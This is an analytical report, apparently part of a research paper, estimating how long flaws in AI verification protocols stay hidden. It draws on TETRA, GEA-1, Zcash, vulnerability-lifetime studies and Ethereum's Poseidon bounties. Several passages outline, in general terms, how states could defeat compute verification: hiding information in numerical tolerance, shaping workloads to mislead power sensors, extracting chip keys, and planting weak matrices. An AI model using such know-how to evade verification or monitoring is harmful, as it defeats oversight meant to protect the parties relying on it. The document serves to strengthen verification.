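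Wilcox and colleagues say that the flaw escaped years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers. Yet Hornby found it less than two months into what Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) describes as a three-month part-time engagement. Schneier, in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, calls the speed embarrassing. During the earlier scrutiny, experts may have spent few hours looking for ways to cheat in that particular part. Hornby also had help from an AI model released the day before the discovery, so the case does not show how far a human expert with the same assignment would have got alone.

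### What an attacker of AI verification has to know

These three systems cannot show how often specialised systems go unexamined. Like proof-of-learning, they are well known because somebody broke them, and the sample leaves out sound systems, systems that outsiders examined promptly and systems whose flaws remain hidden. The gap between first use or design and public disclosure of the flaws was about 28 years for TETRA, 23 for GEA-1 and a little over two for Zcash's original proof system, but an average would describe only these three. The cases are more useful for identifying obstacles to look for in other systems.

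AI verification currently looks most like Zcash. Researchers have published most of the designs discussed so far, often with code, so secrecy and legal risk are minor obstacles for now. It is harder to find people who can judge the designs, because that takes knowledge from at least three professions.

A zero-knowledge proof about a language model must express the model's arithmetic as equations, including its rounding and non-linear steps. To attack the proof, an analyst needs to understand both the algebra of the proof system and how much a small numerical deviation can change the model's output. A cryptographer may accept an approximation as harmless without knowing its effect on the output, and a machine-learning researcher may never realise that the equations allow it.

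An analyst examining recomputation with a tolerance for numerical differences must know how AI chips round numbers, how a model's outputs vary as a result, and how to hide information in that variation. The analyst or a colleague must also understand the hash commitments and random sampling used with the re-run. For proof-of-learning, the analyst must also understand well how training behaves.

Testing hardware attestation and network taps takes other specialists, such as engineers who can extract keys from a chip, interfere with its power supply or build a hidden network connection. Testing power sensors takes someone who can shape a workload so that forbidden computation draws power like permitted computation.

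Finding many of the flaws will probably require knowledge from more than one of these specialities. The TETRA session-key attack combined facts about the final XOR, the relationship between the two derivations, and one manufacturer's random numbers. An analyst who knew only one of these facts would have had no reason to worry. An AI verification protocol could fail in a similar way if its cryptographers assumed that a re-run gives a nearly exact match, its machine-learning experts allowed a generous tolerance, and neither group asked how a cheater could exploit the difference.

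Teams can pool skills. The GEA-1 paper had eight authors, including specialists in cipher design and in mobile networks, and the three-person Midnight Blue team did both the hardware work and the cryptanalysis. But someone has to assemble such a team, and its members may not benefit equally from the result. Reviewers at a cryptography conference might see a clever abuse of numerical tolerance as a machine-learning result, while those at a machine-learning conference might have little interest in a trick with a network cable. This is inference too, since nobody seems to have surveyed potential attackers of these protocols about why they stay away.

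Unstable specifications also deter cryptanalysts. TETRA's designers cannot change its ciphers or its identity encryption without making existing radios incompatible, so a researcher can spend a year on them knowing that they will not have changed by the end. Cankaya's system overview, by contrast, is a working draft, and the designer of a recomputation check can respond to an attack by tightening a threshold. A cryptanalyst may reasonably prefer to wait until the design settles. Designers and future users want the analysis done early, when a break would only require a revision, because a break found later could lose them an agreement.

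There are also few working AI verification systems to attack. Midnight Blue could use an off-the-shelf radio, GEA-1 was in ordinary phones, and Hornby tested his exploit on a private copy of the Zcash network. But an analyst trying to defeat a network tap combined with a recomputation server needs both devices and a cluster of AI chips whose traffic they can manipulate. Few academics have these, and the TETRA flaw that was visible in public documents suggests that analysts may not start on an attack they cannot confirm. Software-only protocols, such as zkLLM and TOPLOC, are much cheaper to test on small models, so outsiders will probably examine them first.

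Hardly anyone depends on most of these protocols yet, either. Meijer and colleagues could explain why TETRA mattered by pointing to police forces and power grids, but an analyst of AI verification has to ask reviewers and funders to care about an agreement that no states have signed. AI's popularity as a research subject may partly make up for this, particularly among machine-learning researchers looking for an easy first paper. It is less likely to attract chip specialists, who already have plenty of deployed products to attack.

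Deployment would remove some of these obstacles by settling the specification and giving the protocol important users, but it could also bring back secrecy. States that install taps and sensors in each other's data centres may classify the details or restrict them to approved manufacturers, as ETSI did with TETRA's ciphers. Independent analysts would then have to obtain the design before they could analyse it.

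## How does more expert attention change the expected time before a flaw surfaces?

Experts will spend fewer hours on a protocol that only a well-equipped team can attack than on one a student can test on a laptop. How much longer its flaws stay hidden depends on how hard they are to find, which nobody has measured for any AI verification protocol. A simple model can still show how the expected time to find a flaw changes with effort, and which assumptions matter most.

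### One flaw and a steady search

Suppose a protocol has one flaw that takes *H* expert-hours to find on average, and analysts spend *h* hours a year looking. Assume each hour has the same chance of success, regardless of how many hours have already been spent. The discovery rate is then *h*/*H* per year, and the mean wait is *H*/*h* years. The chance that somebody finds the flaw within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ht*/*H*).

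The table uses *H* = 2,000, slightly more than one person's working year. That figure and the three levels of effort are illustrative, not estimates. The last column assumes an initial 50% chance that the protocol contained the flaw.

| Expert-hours a year | Mean wait | Chance of discovery within two years | Chance that the flaw exists after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 years | 10% | 48% |
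| 1,000 | 2 years | 63% | 27% |
| 4,000 | 6 months | 98% | 2% |

How long a flaw takes to surface depends largely on luck. At 1,000 hours of expert attention a year, the mean wait is two years, but 5% of such flaws would survive for more than six.

The top row may be closest to current practice. We guessed earlier that the whole field supplies 3,600 expert-hours of attack work a year. If analysts split that evenly among five families of methods with six protocols each, every protocol would get 120 hours. Six is a made-up number. Analysts also probably concentrate on a few prominent targets, so many protocols may get less.

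The one well-documented case, proof-of-learning, barely narrows the estimate of the expected time. A flaw surfaced after about five months, which at the usual 95% confidence level is compatible with a mean wait of anywhere from six weeks to 16 years.

### What a quiet period is worth

Bayes' rule gives the last column of the table. It multiplies the initial odds that the flaw exists by e^(−*T*/*H*), where *T* is the total hours analysts have spent without finding anything. After 2,000 fruitless hours, even odds become 0.37 to 1, which is a 27% chance. Getting from 50% down to 1% takes about 9,200 hours, which is a little over two years at 4,000 hours a year, or 92 years at 100 hours a year.

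The chance that a protocol still contains the flaw depends on how many hours people have spent studying it, regardless of how long it has been public. A protocol that has received 100 hours of study a year for a decade has a 38% chance of containing the flaw, compared with 27% for one that has received 4,000 hours a year for six months.

The estimate also depends on how likely a flaw seemed at the start. Someone who believes new protocols nearly always contain a serious flaw might start at 90%, and would still be at 77% after 2,000 hours of expert review that turned up no flaw.

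Observers rarely know how many hours analysts have spent on a protocol. Suppose a verifier thinks that a protocol received either 100 or 4,000 hours a year and has no idea which. After two years in which no flaw is found, the verifier should put the chance of a flaw at about 32%. Learning the true number would move that estimate to 48% if it was 100 hours, or to 2% if it was 4,000. A public record of who looked, for how long and at which parts would therefore be useful even if no analyst had found a flaw.

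### A rival who searches in secret

A state may also be looking for the same flaw without disclosing what it finds. If its analysts are as good as the public ones, each side's chance of finding the flaw first equals its share of the total analyst hours, so the public analysts find it first with probability *h*_public/(*h*_public + *h*_rival).

The verifier will also want to know how long the rival can expect to be the only one who knows about the flaw. The rival finds it first with probability *h*_rival/(*h*_public + *h*_rival). In the model, past failures don't bring success any closer, so the public's mean wait from that moment is still *H*/*h*_public years. Multiplying the two gives the expected period of exclusive knowledge, averaged over all cases, including those where the public finds the flaw first and the period is zero. In the table, *H* stays at 2,000 and the rival spends 4,000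 hours a year.

| Public expert-hours a year | Chance that the public finds the flaw first | Expected time during which only the rival knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 1.6 years |
| 2,000 | 33% | 8 months |
| 4,000 | 50% | 3 months |
| 16,000 | 80% | 0.025 years (9 days) |

An 80% chance of finding the flaw before the rival does takes 16,000 public hours a year, four times the rival's effort and more than four times the guess for the whole field. Doubling public effort from 1,000 to 2,000 hours still leaves the rival likely to find the flaw first, but it cuts the expected period of secret knowledge by more than half (last column). A state that cheats needs the flaw to stay secret for as long as the cheating lasts, so public discovery is useful even if the rival finds the flaw first.

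Assuming equal skill probably overstates the public's chances. The rival can read everything public analysts publish, including partial results, while those analysts learn nothing from the rival. It can also rehearse on a replica of the equipment, as Cankaya described. If these advantages halve the hours the rival needs, the public's chance in the first row drops from 20% to 11%.

### Where the model is too simple

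An analyst who finds a flaw might sell it, keep it for later use, or stay silent under a contract. If only half of the public finders report, the mean wait for a public report at 1,000 hours a year doubles to four years, and after two years without a report, the chance of a flaw is 38% instead of 27%. Even an honest finder may delay, as when Zcash's developers waited eleven months before telling users about a flaw. If a silent finder sells the flaw to the rival, the hours spent finding it count toward the rival's effort.

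Analysts also repeat each other's work. The exponential curve already allows for some repetition, because it treats each hour as a random draw, which may land on something already checked. But real analysts overlap more than random draws would, because they read the same papers, try the same standard attacks first, and skip the parts that look dull or safe. If half of the 4,000 hours repeat the other half, they count as 2,000, and the chance that a flaw exists after two years with no flaw found is 12% rather than 2%. Hours supplied by AI models also count toward *h*, with the same reduction for repetition.

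There may be some flaws that nobody who is looking can find. SIKE, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, withstood about a decade of study until two cryptographers broke it in 2022 with the help of a 1997 theorem from pure mathematics. More hours from people who don't know the necessary idea won't reveal such a flaw, however skilled they are. If one possible flaw in ten is of this kind, and the chance of a flaw starts at 50%, then even an endless search that finds nothing can't lower that chance below about 9%.

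Using a single value of *H* is the model's most misleading simplification. Suppose half of all flaws take an average of 500 hours to find, half take 20,000, and nobody knows which kind a protocol has. Analysts working 1,000 hours a year find 98% of the easy flaws within two years but only 10% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. Quadrupling the effort raises the total to 66%, because hardly any easy flaws remain to be found. In the original model, the same increase raises the chance from 63% to 98%. Finding nothing is also weaker evidence that a protocol is sound. If it had a 50% chance of containing a flaw at the start, it still has a 25% chance after analysts spend 8,000 hours without finding one.

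### Reliability growth in large systems

Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to predict how quickly testing makes a program reliable. If a share *E* of random tests would trigger a particular bug, the bug survives *t* tests with probability e^(−*Et*). But the failure rate of a large program falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. To get 10,000 hours between failures, engineers have to test for at least 10,000 hours.

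Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, a Cambridge technical report from 1999, explained why. Testers remove the easy bugs early and are left with harder ones. In a large, well-tested program, the number of initial bugs with a trigger rate near ε turns out to be about *k*/ε, where *k* is a constant that reflects the quality of the code. Roughly as many bugs take 100 to 1,000 hours to appear as take 1,000 to 10,000. Each bug causes failures at rate ε for as long as it survives, which it does with probability e^(−ε*t*). Adding up all of them gives

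∫ ε · (*k*/ε) · e^(−ε*t*) dε = *k*/*t*.

Each tenfold increase in total testing therefore uncovers about as many bugs as the previous one. If protocols behave similarly, going from 100 hours of attack work to 1,000 would expose about as many flaws as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An extra hour would then expose the most flaws in the protocols that have been studied least, which is an argument for spending scarce expert time on neglected protocols rather than well-studied ones.

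The theory also helps explain why bringing in a new analyst can be more useful than another month of work from the old one. Brady and colleagues point out that testers concentrate on what they know, so the failure rate they observe applies only to the part of the program they have tested. In their experience, a debugging team made rapid progress, reached diminishing returns, and then handed the program to another tester, who quickly found several important bugs. They recommend that different testers work in parallel, since each will then find bugs more often than if they took turns.

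### Does publishing the design help the attacker?

Publishing a design helps everyone who wants to break it, including the rival. Anderson argued in 2002 that in an ideal world this makes no difference to security. He developed the argument in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, in which closing a system makes each bug λ times harder to find. He cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. An attacker then finds a given stock of bugs λ times more slowly. But the defenders' *t* hours of testing are also only as effective as *t*/λ hours on an open system, so they leave more bugs behind. The failure rate is (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ), where *K* plays the same role as *k* above. The two λs cancel, which gives *K*/*t* again.

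Suppose that publication makes the flaw five times easier to find for both the public and a rival. The public's chance of finding it first stays at 20%, because its share of the search hours doesn't change. But both searches go faster, so the expected time during which only the rival knows about the flaw falls from 1.6 years to about four months.

In AI verification, secrecy would also hinder public analysts more than a state that is party to the agreement, since the state will have the specification anyway, and probably the equipment. If secrecy made the search five times harder only for public analysts, their chance of finding the flaw first would drop from 20% to about 5%, and the expected period of secret knowledge would rise to 9.5 years.

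Anderson's result holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent, testers find them at random, and developers fix them at once. He spends most of the paper on how these conditions fail in practice, and several of his examples are relevant to niche protocols.

The closest case is the security processor that banks use to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers. These devices had been around for about 20 years when the first attacks on them were published in late 2000. Researchers soon found many more, and Anderson writes that the technology became largely ineffective. The two decades without a published attack had been almost no evidence of security, because few people outside the payment industry had taken any notice of the devices, even though some of the manuals were online. The case also shows that *h* and *H* are not constant. A first break attracts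 more analysts and gives them an idea to reuse, so discoveries tend to cluster.

The value of an hour also depends on who is reviewing. Anderson thinks evaluators paid by the vendor are often far worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a system after its release, such as competitors and ambitious research students. If he is right, a thousand hours of vendor-paid review should count in the model as far fewer than a thousand.

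He also gives an extreme case in which the large number of bugs favours the attacker. If a system has a million bugs, and each would take a billion hours to find, an attacker who needs only one will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of removing the one the attacker found.

If a protocol's software had ten independent flaws that each took an average of 2,000 hours to find, a rival spending 4,000 hours a year would find its first after 18 days on average. Public analysts spending 1,000 hours a year would need almost six years to find all ten. The rival's advantage is much smaller when the protocol contains only one flaw, because both sides have to find the same one. This is a good reason to keep protocols and their code small, as Cankaya wants for network taps.

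### How long flaws survive in OpenBSD

Most measurements of how long real flaws go undiscovered come from ordinary software. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that finding and patching flaws improved security much. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If so, years of work would not have noticeably reduced the number of flaws left to find.

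In 2006, Ozment and Schechter tested this with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They chose the operating system OpenBSD because its developers give security unusual priority. If even its flaws did not become rarer, those of other systems presumably wouldn't either. They collected the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and searched the archive of code changes to find when each had entered the system. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied, which had about ten million lines of code. They followed this group over time because new code could not add to it.

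Reports from the group fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow decline. Half of the 87 flaws took more than 2.6 years to surface, and this median is a lower limit because some flaws had surely not been found yet. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the period, but that estimate depends on a curve fitted to widely scattered points. Exponential models did not fit. Only one of the seven models they tried passed their tests, and in that model the discovery rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, as in the theory of Brady and colleagues.

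The study cannot show whether the remaining flaws were harder to find or people were looking less, because, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) give some reason to worry about this. In *Software Security Economics*, they looked at fixes in Mozilla, Apache and Tomcat, and found that at Mozilla the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Fixing flaws is different from searching for them, but discoveries could plausibly also follow the number of people at work.

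In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, covering 263 vulnerabilities. They found a shorter median lifetime of 477 days, although a tenth of the flaws lasted more than seven years. The median may be shorter partly because, when a flaw's origin was unclear, they used the latest possible date for their main figures, while Ozment and Schechter used the earliest.

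They also compared OpenBSD with the Firefox web browser, where the median was 308 days. They suggest that Firefox's much larger developer community may be one reason, along with its several test releases and mature bug-tracking system. The model would predict this, but Firefox's flaws may simply be easier to find.

### How long secret exploits last

These studies cover flaws that somebody reported. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had rarer data, 207 exploits from a private group that finds flaws and writes code to take advantage of them. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws for which the vendor has released no fix. More than half were still unknown to the public. With this data, they could study how long a flaw known to one skilled team stays hidden from everyone else, which is close to the period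 of exclusive knowledge in the race.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* analysed the 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear status, using methods that allow for flaws still secret when the study ended. Flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter surfaced within 1.5 years, half within 5.1 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years.

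Ablon and Bogart judged that a constant discovery rate, which the simple model assumes, suited the data best. The fit is fairly good. With a mean of 6.9 years, the model would put the same three points at 2.0, 4.8 and 9.6 years. The slight excess of early discoveries might mean that some flaws were easier to find than others, but the sample is too small to be sure.

They found no sign that flaws in open-source and closed-source software had different lifetimes, which agrees with Anderson's argument but doesn't prove it, for the same reason.

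Ablon and Bogart also calculated that others find and disclose a median of 5.76% of a stockpile in a year. If flaws surfaced at a constant rate, a mean life of 6.9 years would imply over 13% a year. The stockpile figure is presumably lower in part because it includes exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those whose flaws disappeared when developers rewrote the code. Over the full 14 years, about 40% of the exploits became public.

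Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who gave shorter lifetimes than RAND's, with an average nearer to one year and a maximum of three. He based these figures on his impression rather than a dataset, and his company had announced in 2016 that it would disclose the flaws in its customer feed after 90 days, which may have affected the lifetimes he saw. But RAND's data come from a single group, and other groups may look for different kinds of flaw.

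RAND could count only discoveries that became public. Its figures measure how slowly the public finds a flaw that someone already knows in secret, but a verifier would want to know how many others have secretly found it. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, critics of government secrecy worry most about adversaries who rediscover a flaw and keep it to themselves.

### Why these lifetimes transfer only in part

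All of these studies measure time in years, so at best we can infer the ratio *H*/*h* from them. A lifetime of 6.9 years could result from easy flaws and few searchers, or from hard flaws and many searchers. If the flaws in an AI verification protocol were as hard to find as those in RAND's sample and received a tenth of the attention, their average lifetime would be 69 years. But a protocol that nobody has examined may contain mistakes that a specialist would notice in a week. We can't tell from the software data which of these is closer to the truth.

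Ordinary software also gets help that a protocol may not. Programs crash, users complain, and automated tools can test a program with millions of odd inputs. Honest use won't reveal a soundness flaw, as with Zcash's Orchard pool. Exploits also stop working when developers rewrite the code for unrelated reasons, and researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most exploits end this way. Two states that have spent years negotiating a protocol are unlikely to rewrite it every few months.

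The number of flaws also differs. OpenBSD had dozens of known flaws, enough to plot a decline in the rate of discovery. A protocol's rules might fit into a 30-page paper and contain one serious flaw or none, which is too few to show whether discoveries are slowing. The software that implements the protocol is more like OpenBSD, so flaw lifetimes from such studies are a better guide to coding errors than to design mistakes.

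Most software flaws are fixed soon after they surface, because the vendor can release a patch. If researchers published a soundness flaw in a protocol that two rival states had already installed, either state could use it to cheat until both governments agreed on a repair and on how to treat the records collected under the old rules.

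## What have bounties for cryptanalysis achieved?

A sponsor who wants experts to spend more hours attacking a design can offer a bounty, a prize for whoever breaks it first. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, has tried this several times. In November 2024 it began offering prizes for attacks on Poseidon, a young hash function that it hoped to build into Ethereum. It had a lot to lose from a bad choice, since the coins that secured the network were worth around $80 billion in August 2026, according to Ivezic (2026) in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*. He describes the programme as an attempt to buy in two years the scrutiny that SHA-2, a family of standard hash functions, has accumulated since 2001.

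### How to attack a weakened hash function

Zero-knowledge proofs often have to show that somebody computed a hash correctly. Standard hashes operate on individual bits, while many proof systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime, so these hashes are inefficient to express in those systems. According to Ivezic, one step of a SHA-type hash can take tens of thousands of equations, while the Poseidon hash often needs only hundreds.

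*Poseidon* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2021) builds its function from simple arithmetic. The function transforms a row of numbers in rounds. Each round adds constants, raises numbers to a small power such as 3 or 5, and mixes the row by multiplying it by a matrix. Full rounds raise every number to the power, while partial rounds raise only one to save computation.

This simplicity also helps attackers, who can write the output as a polynomial in an unknown input and solve it. When the power is 5, each round multiplies the polynomial's degree by five. After 14 rounds the degree is about six billion, and a large computer can just about solve a polynomial of that degree. The versions meant for real use have enough rounds to make the polynomial far too hard to solve.

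The Foundation therefore published weakened versions of the function with fewer rounds. Sanso (2025), in *Breaking Poseidon with Graeffe*, describes the task as finding an input and an output that both contain zeros in prescribed places. Finding such a pair can take days, but anyone can check it by running the function once. *Bounty program for Poseidon Hash Initiative* sets difficulty levels of 24, 28, 32 and 40 bits, compared with 128 bits for real use. Each extra bit is meant to double the work. A cryptanalyst who can't break the full function can still earn money and recognition for partial progress.

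### Budgets and claims

The Ethereum Foundation started with a total fund of $500,000 (*Cryptanalysis Bounties and Research Grants*, 2024). By May 2026 the announced ceilings had grown to more than $1.5 million, according to Khovratovich's *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (2026). Khovratovich helped design Poseidon and helps run the programme, though he says Poseidon's designers stayed out of decisions on grants and bounties.

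| Budget line | Announced ceiling | Claims by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties 2025 | $130,000 | About $85,000 |
| Bounties 2026 | $150,000 | $6,000, and a further $10,000 submitted |
| Awards for attack papers 2026 | $90,000 | None listed (deadline 31 December 2026) |
| Collision prize | $992,000 | $32,000 |
| Short-term grants 2026 | $160,000 | Not a prize |

The known claims add up to about $123,000, or 9% of the combined maximum for prizes and awards. This sum is not a record of payments, and Ivezic notes that the Foundation has not published a total for what it spent.

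The next table gives the dates of the claims on the 2025 bounties, which opened in late 2024. The columns are versions of Poseidon, or of its faster successor Poseidon2, that work with numbers of different sizes. KoalaBear and Mersenne are the names of two 31-bit primes.

| Difficulty and prize | Poseidon2, KoalaBear | Poseidon2, Mersenne | Poseidon, 256-bit | Poseidon2, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
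| 24 bits, $4,000 | 30 Nov 2024 | 29 Nov 2024 (probable) | 9 Dec 2024 | 23 Apr 2025 |
| 28 bits, $6,000 | 29 Nov 2024 | By Mar 2025 | 31 Dec 2024 | 27 Apr 2025 |
| 32 bits, $10,000 | 5 Dec 2024 | By Mar 2025 | Unclaimed | 24 May 2025 |
| 40 bits, $15,000 | Not offered | 5 Nov 2025 | Unclaimed | Unclaimed |

Most of the dates come from Khovratovich's slides, which he had an AI model produce. The slides leave out two of the Mersenne levels and date another to November 2025, but *Solving CICO-2 bounty instances of Poseidon* (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2025) had already presented solutions to all three in March 2025. The $85,000 figure is based on the assumption that the two missing levels paid the usual amounts.

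The Foundation advertised the programme on 28 November 2024, and the first claims arrived a day or two later. Some of the instances were far too easy. Four of those that Bak and colleagues solved, worth $20,000 between them, took about six seconds of computing in total, although working out the method presumably took much longer.

The organisers had misjudged the difficulty because they based their estimate on the cost of Gröbner bases, a general method for solving systems of equations. Bak and colleagues instead used resultants, which turn two equations in two unknowns into one equation in one unknown. On the easiest Mersenne instance, their method took about 2^19 steps rather than the expected 2^37, roughly 300,000 times fewer.

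For the 256-bit version, the organisers instead underestimated the work. They expected the easiest level to take about 2^31 steps, but it took the same team about 2^43, which meant eight hours and 250 gigabytes of memory. The next level took eight and a half days and 1.3 terabytes. Zhao and Ding (2025) found a much faster way to solve such polynomials, but they were also slowed by moving data in and out of memory, and concluded that the security margin was larger than expected.

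### What unclaimed prizes are worth as evidence

When the 2025 bounties closed on 1 December, three levels worth $40,000 had no winner. On its own, this is weak evidence of strength, because an observer would need to know how long people spent trying. A bounty pays nothing for failure, so people who fail have little reason to report their hours.

The levels just below help fill that gap. Somebody reached the 28-bit level on the 256-bit version and the 32-bit level on the 64-bit version, so capable people were trying. The point where they stopped shows roughly how far the known attacks reach. A bounty on the full function alone would have produced no claims, and nobody could have told whether experts had failed or had never looked.

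A bounty can also be claimed without finding a weakness. To win the collision prize, a claimant must find two inputs whose hashes agree in their first few numbers. A match in the first three earns $32,000, and the prize doubles with each further number, up to $512,000 for seven. Each number has about 31 bits, so three make 93. By the birthday effect, anyone who computes about 2^46.5 (100 trillion) hashes can expect to find two that match in 93 bits. This brute-force search is affordable on rented hardware and works against any hash function, however strong. Whoever claimed the first tier on 6 April 2026 may therefore have found no weakness. The next tier would take about 46,000 times as much brute-force work for only twice the money, so a claim there would be much stronger evidence of a weakness.

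### The attack that ended Poseidon2

The most consequential result was an attack on Poseidon2's matrices. An ideal mixing matrix is called MDS. When it mixes a non-zero row of *t* numbers, the number of non-zero entries before and after mixing totals at least *t* + 1, so a change to one number spreads to all of them. The matrix in Poseidon2's full rounds takes less computation but is not MDS.

*Round skips for Poseidon* (Rodríguez García, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit the difference. The matrix works on blocks of four numbers. If the attacker adds some values to one block and subtracts them from another, the changes stay inside those two blocks because they cancel everywhere else. Poseidon2 then raises the numbers to an odd power, which turns opposite inputs into opposite outputs. If the attacker has also chosen the fixed numbers suitably, the pattern survives into the next round.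 The attacker can then start the polynomial at that point, treating the numbers there as new unknowns. Each round skipped this way divides the polynomial's degree by 3, 5 or 7.

*Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, February 2026) presented the attack. For one recommended version, it cut the computation required by the best algebraic collision search by a factor of 2^106. That version still met its claimed security level because its designers had left a large margin.

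The Foundation moved its 2026 bounties to the original design, now called Poseidon1, which has an MDS matrix. Khovratovich worked out that an attacker can skip an even number *m* of rounds only if the non-zero entries before and after mixing total at most 4*t*/*m* in at least one case. For four rounds that limit is *t*, but with an MDS matrix the total is always at least *t* + 1, so nobody can skip four rounds of Poseidon1 in this way. His formula does not rule out skipping three, but nobody had done so by May 2026.

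It is unclear whether prize money, a grant or ordinary university research led to this attack. Rodríguez García's worked example is the hardest Mersenne instance, for which somebody claimed $15,000 in November 2025, so the attack may have won that prize. ETH Zurich, where he works, is on the list of 2026 grants for further work on round skipping, but that money came after the attack. The Foundation did supply a target and act on the result. Khovratovich's timeline dates the decision on Poseidon2 to a retreat in October 2025, so the organisers probably knew about the problem before the paper came out.

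### What remained unknown at full strength

In June 2026, *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) reported that the recommended versions were still intact. Two papers that summer attacked the full number of rounds, but only with mixing matrices specially built to make the attacks work. *Midpoint Reset* (Jo, 2026) found a collision for all 28 rounds of a KoalaBear version, and *Slipway* (Vitto, 2026) solved the zeros problem for the same version. Neither broke Poseidon with its normal matrix, but the special matrices passed the designers' checks. A party that chooses the matrix could therefore plant a weakness that the checks would miss, which is a reason for rival states not to let either side choose such values alone.

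*How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, 2026) reports an attack on 28 of 31 rounds. This is further from a break than it sounds, because the three missing rounds are full rounds from the start of the function, and full rounds resist algebraic attacks better than partial ones.

Ivezic reports that the Foundation paused the collision prize on 1 August 2026, with four tiers worth $960,000 still open. It had planned to run the prize until January 2029. The Foundation more likely paused it because it was about to abandon Poseidon for a standard hash function than because of Jo's collision, which he had submitted the day before. Nothing links the submission to the pause. One of the Foundation's researchers announced the switch twelve days after the pause, and by November the choice had narrowed to a single hash, according to Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation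 researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*.

After 20 months, nobody had published a practical break of a recommended version or could say with confidence how much computation a full-strength attack would take. A grant-funded study described in Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”* found no sign that the most practical versions were vulnerable to algebraic attacks, but it did find that some less typical ones were weaker than earlier analysis had predicted. Khovratovich listed quantum attacks as largely unexplored, along with Poseidon's use in the Fiat–Shamir method, where a hash replaces the verifier's random questions. A zero-knowledge proof about an AI model might well use Poseidon this way.

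### New analysts or the usual ones?

Between two and four teams seem to have won the twelve prizes claimed from the 2025 bounties. Bak, Bariant and colleagues won seven, worth about $46,000. *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances* (2026), their paper, also reports that another team beat them to the easiest 256-bit level. Zhao and Ding solved challenges worth $20,000, which matches the total for the three 64-bit prizes. Nobody has publicly established who won the $15,000 for the hardest Mersenne level.

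The winners with known names were already specialists. The main trick for skipping a first round comes from a 2022 paper that Bariant wrote with three other cryptographers. Bak and colleagues say that solvers had used this trick on the Foundation's previous Poseidon challenges. Ding was an established cryptographer known for work on systems of polynomial equations. The prizes probably led specialists to work on Poseidon sooner, or for longer, than they otherwise would have, but they don't appear to have turned outsiders into cryptanalysts.

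Researchers other than the known winners also studied Poseidon. *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols* (Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan, 2026) came mainly from Yerevan State University, and Li and Wang (2026) came from East China Normal University. The bounties are hard to credit for this, because Poseidon was already widely used and researchers had other reasons to study it. Recruitment also seems to have taken some effort. In February 2025 the programme extended a funding deadline, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum considers Poseidon hash to boost zero-knowledge proof efficiency* reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin publicly urged cryptographers to take part.

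Some of the work was duplicated. Zhao and Ding published their method in May 2025, within days of *Attacking Poseidon via Graeffe-Based Root-Finding over NTT-Friendly Fields* (Sanso and Vitto, 2025), which presented a closely related method found independently. Sanso works for the Foundation and helps to run the programme. A sponsor may not mind duplication, since it pays only the first team. But analysts who expect to be beaten may not enter, and those who do enter will tend to try whatever looks quickest.

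### The earlier bounties and the Proximity Prize

The Foundation had run a smaller programme from November 2021, offering $200,000 for attacks on four hash functions made for zero-knowledge proofs. The Ethereum Foundation's *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* notes that the initial challenges for two of them, MiMC and Poseidon, "were broken and were replaced", so the organisers had trouble setting the difficulty then as well. The round-skipping trick used on those challenges contributed to the 2026 attack on Poseidon2. The timing makes it plausible that the 2021 prizes helped to prompt the trick. If they did, their most valuable result took more than four years to appear.

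The $1 million Proximity Prize instead rewards answers to a mathematical question. Many proof systems have the prover commit to long tables of values, which the verifier checks by sampling. An honest table lists the values of a low-degree polynomial, so it is a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code. To save work, the verifier tests a randomly weighted sum of several tables. This is sound only if a table that is far from every codeword nearly always makes the sum far from every codeword too. Mathematicians have proved this up to a certain distance. Designers conjectured that it also holds at larger distances, because they could then use fewer samples and make smaller proofs.

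In November 2025 several papers refuted the strongest form of the conjecture. *When Lists Go Super Saiyan*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the prize helped drive this work. The prize probably drew attention to the subject, but the Foundation had announced it only shortly before the papers appeared, and one of them grew out of its authors' earlier attack on a signature scheme. The damage was small. *Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2025), a commentary on the papers, estimates that one common setting needs about 103 samples instead of 100. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) set out the remaining questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*. It is not established whether any of the million dollars has been awarded.

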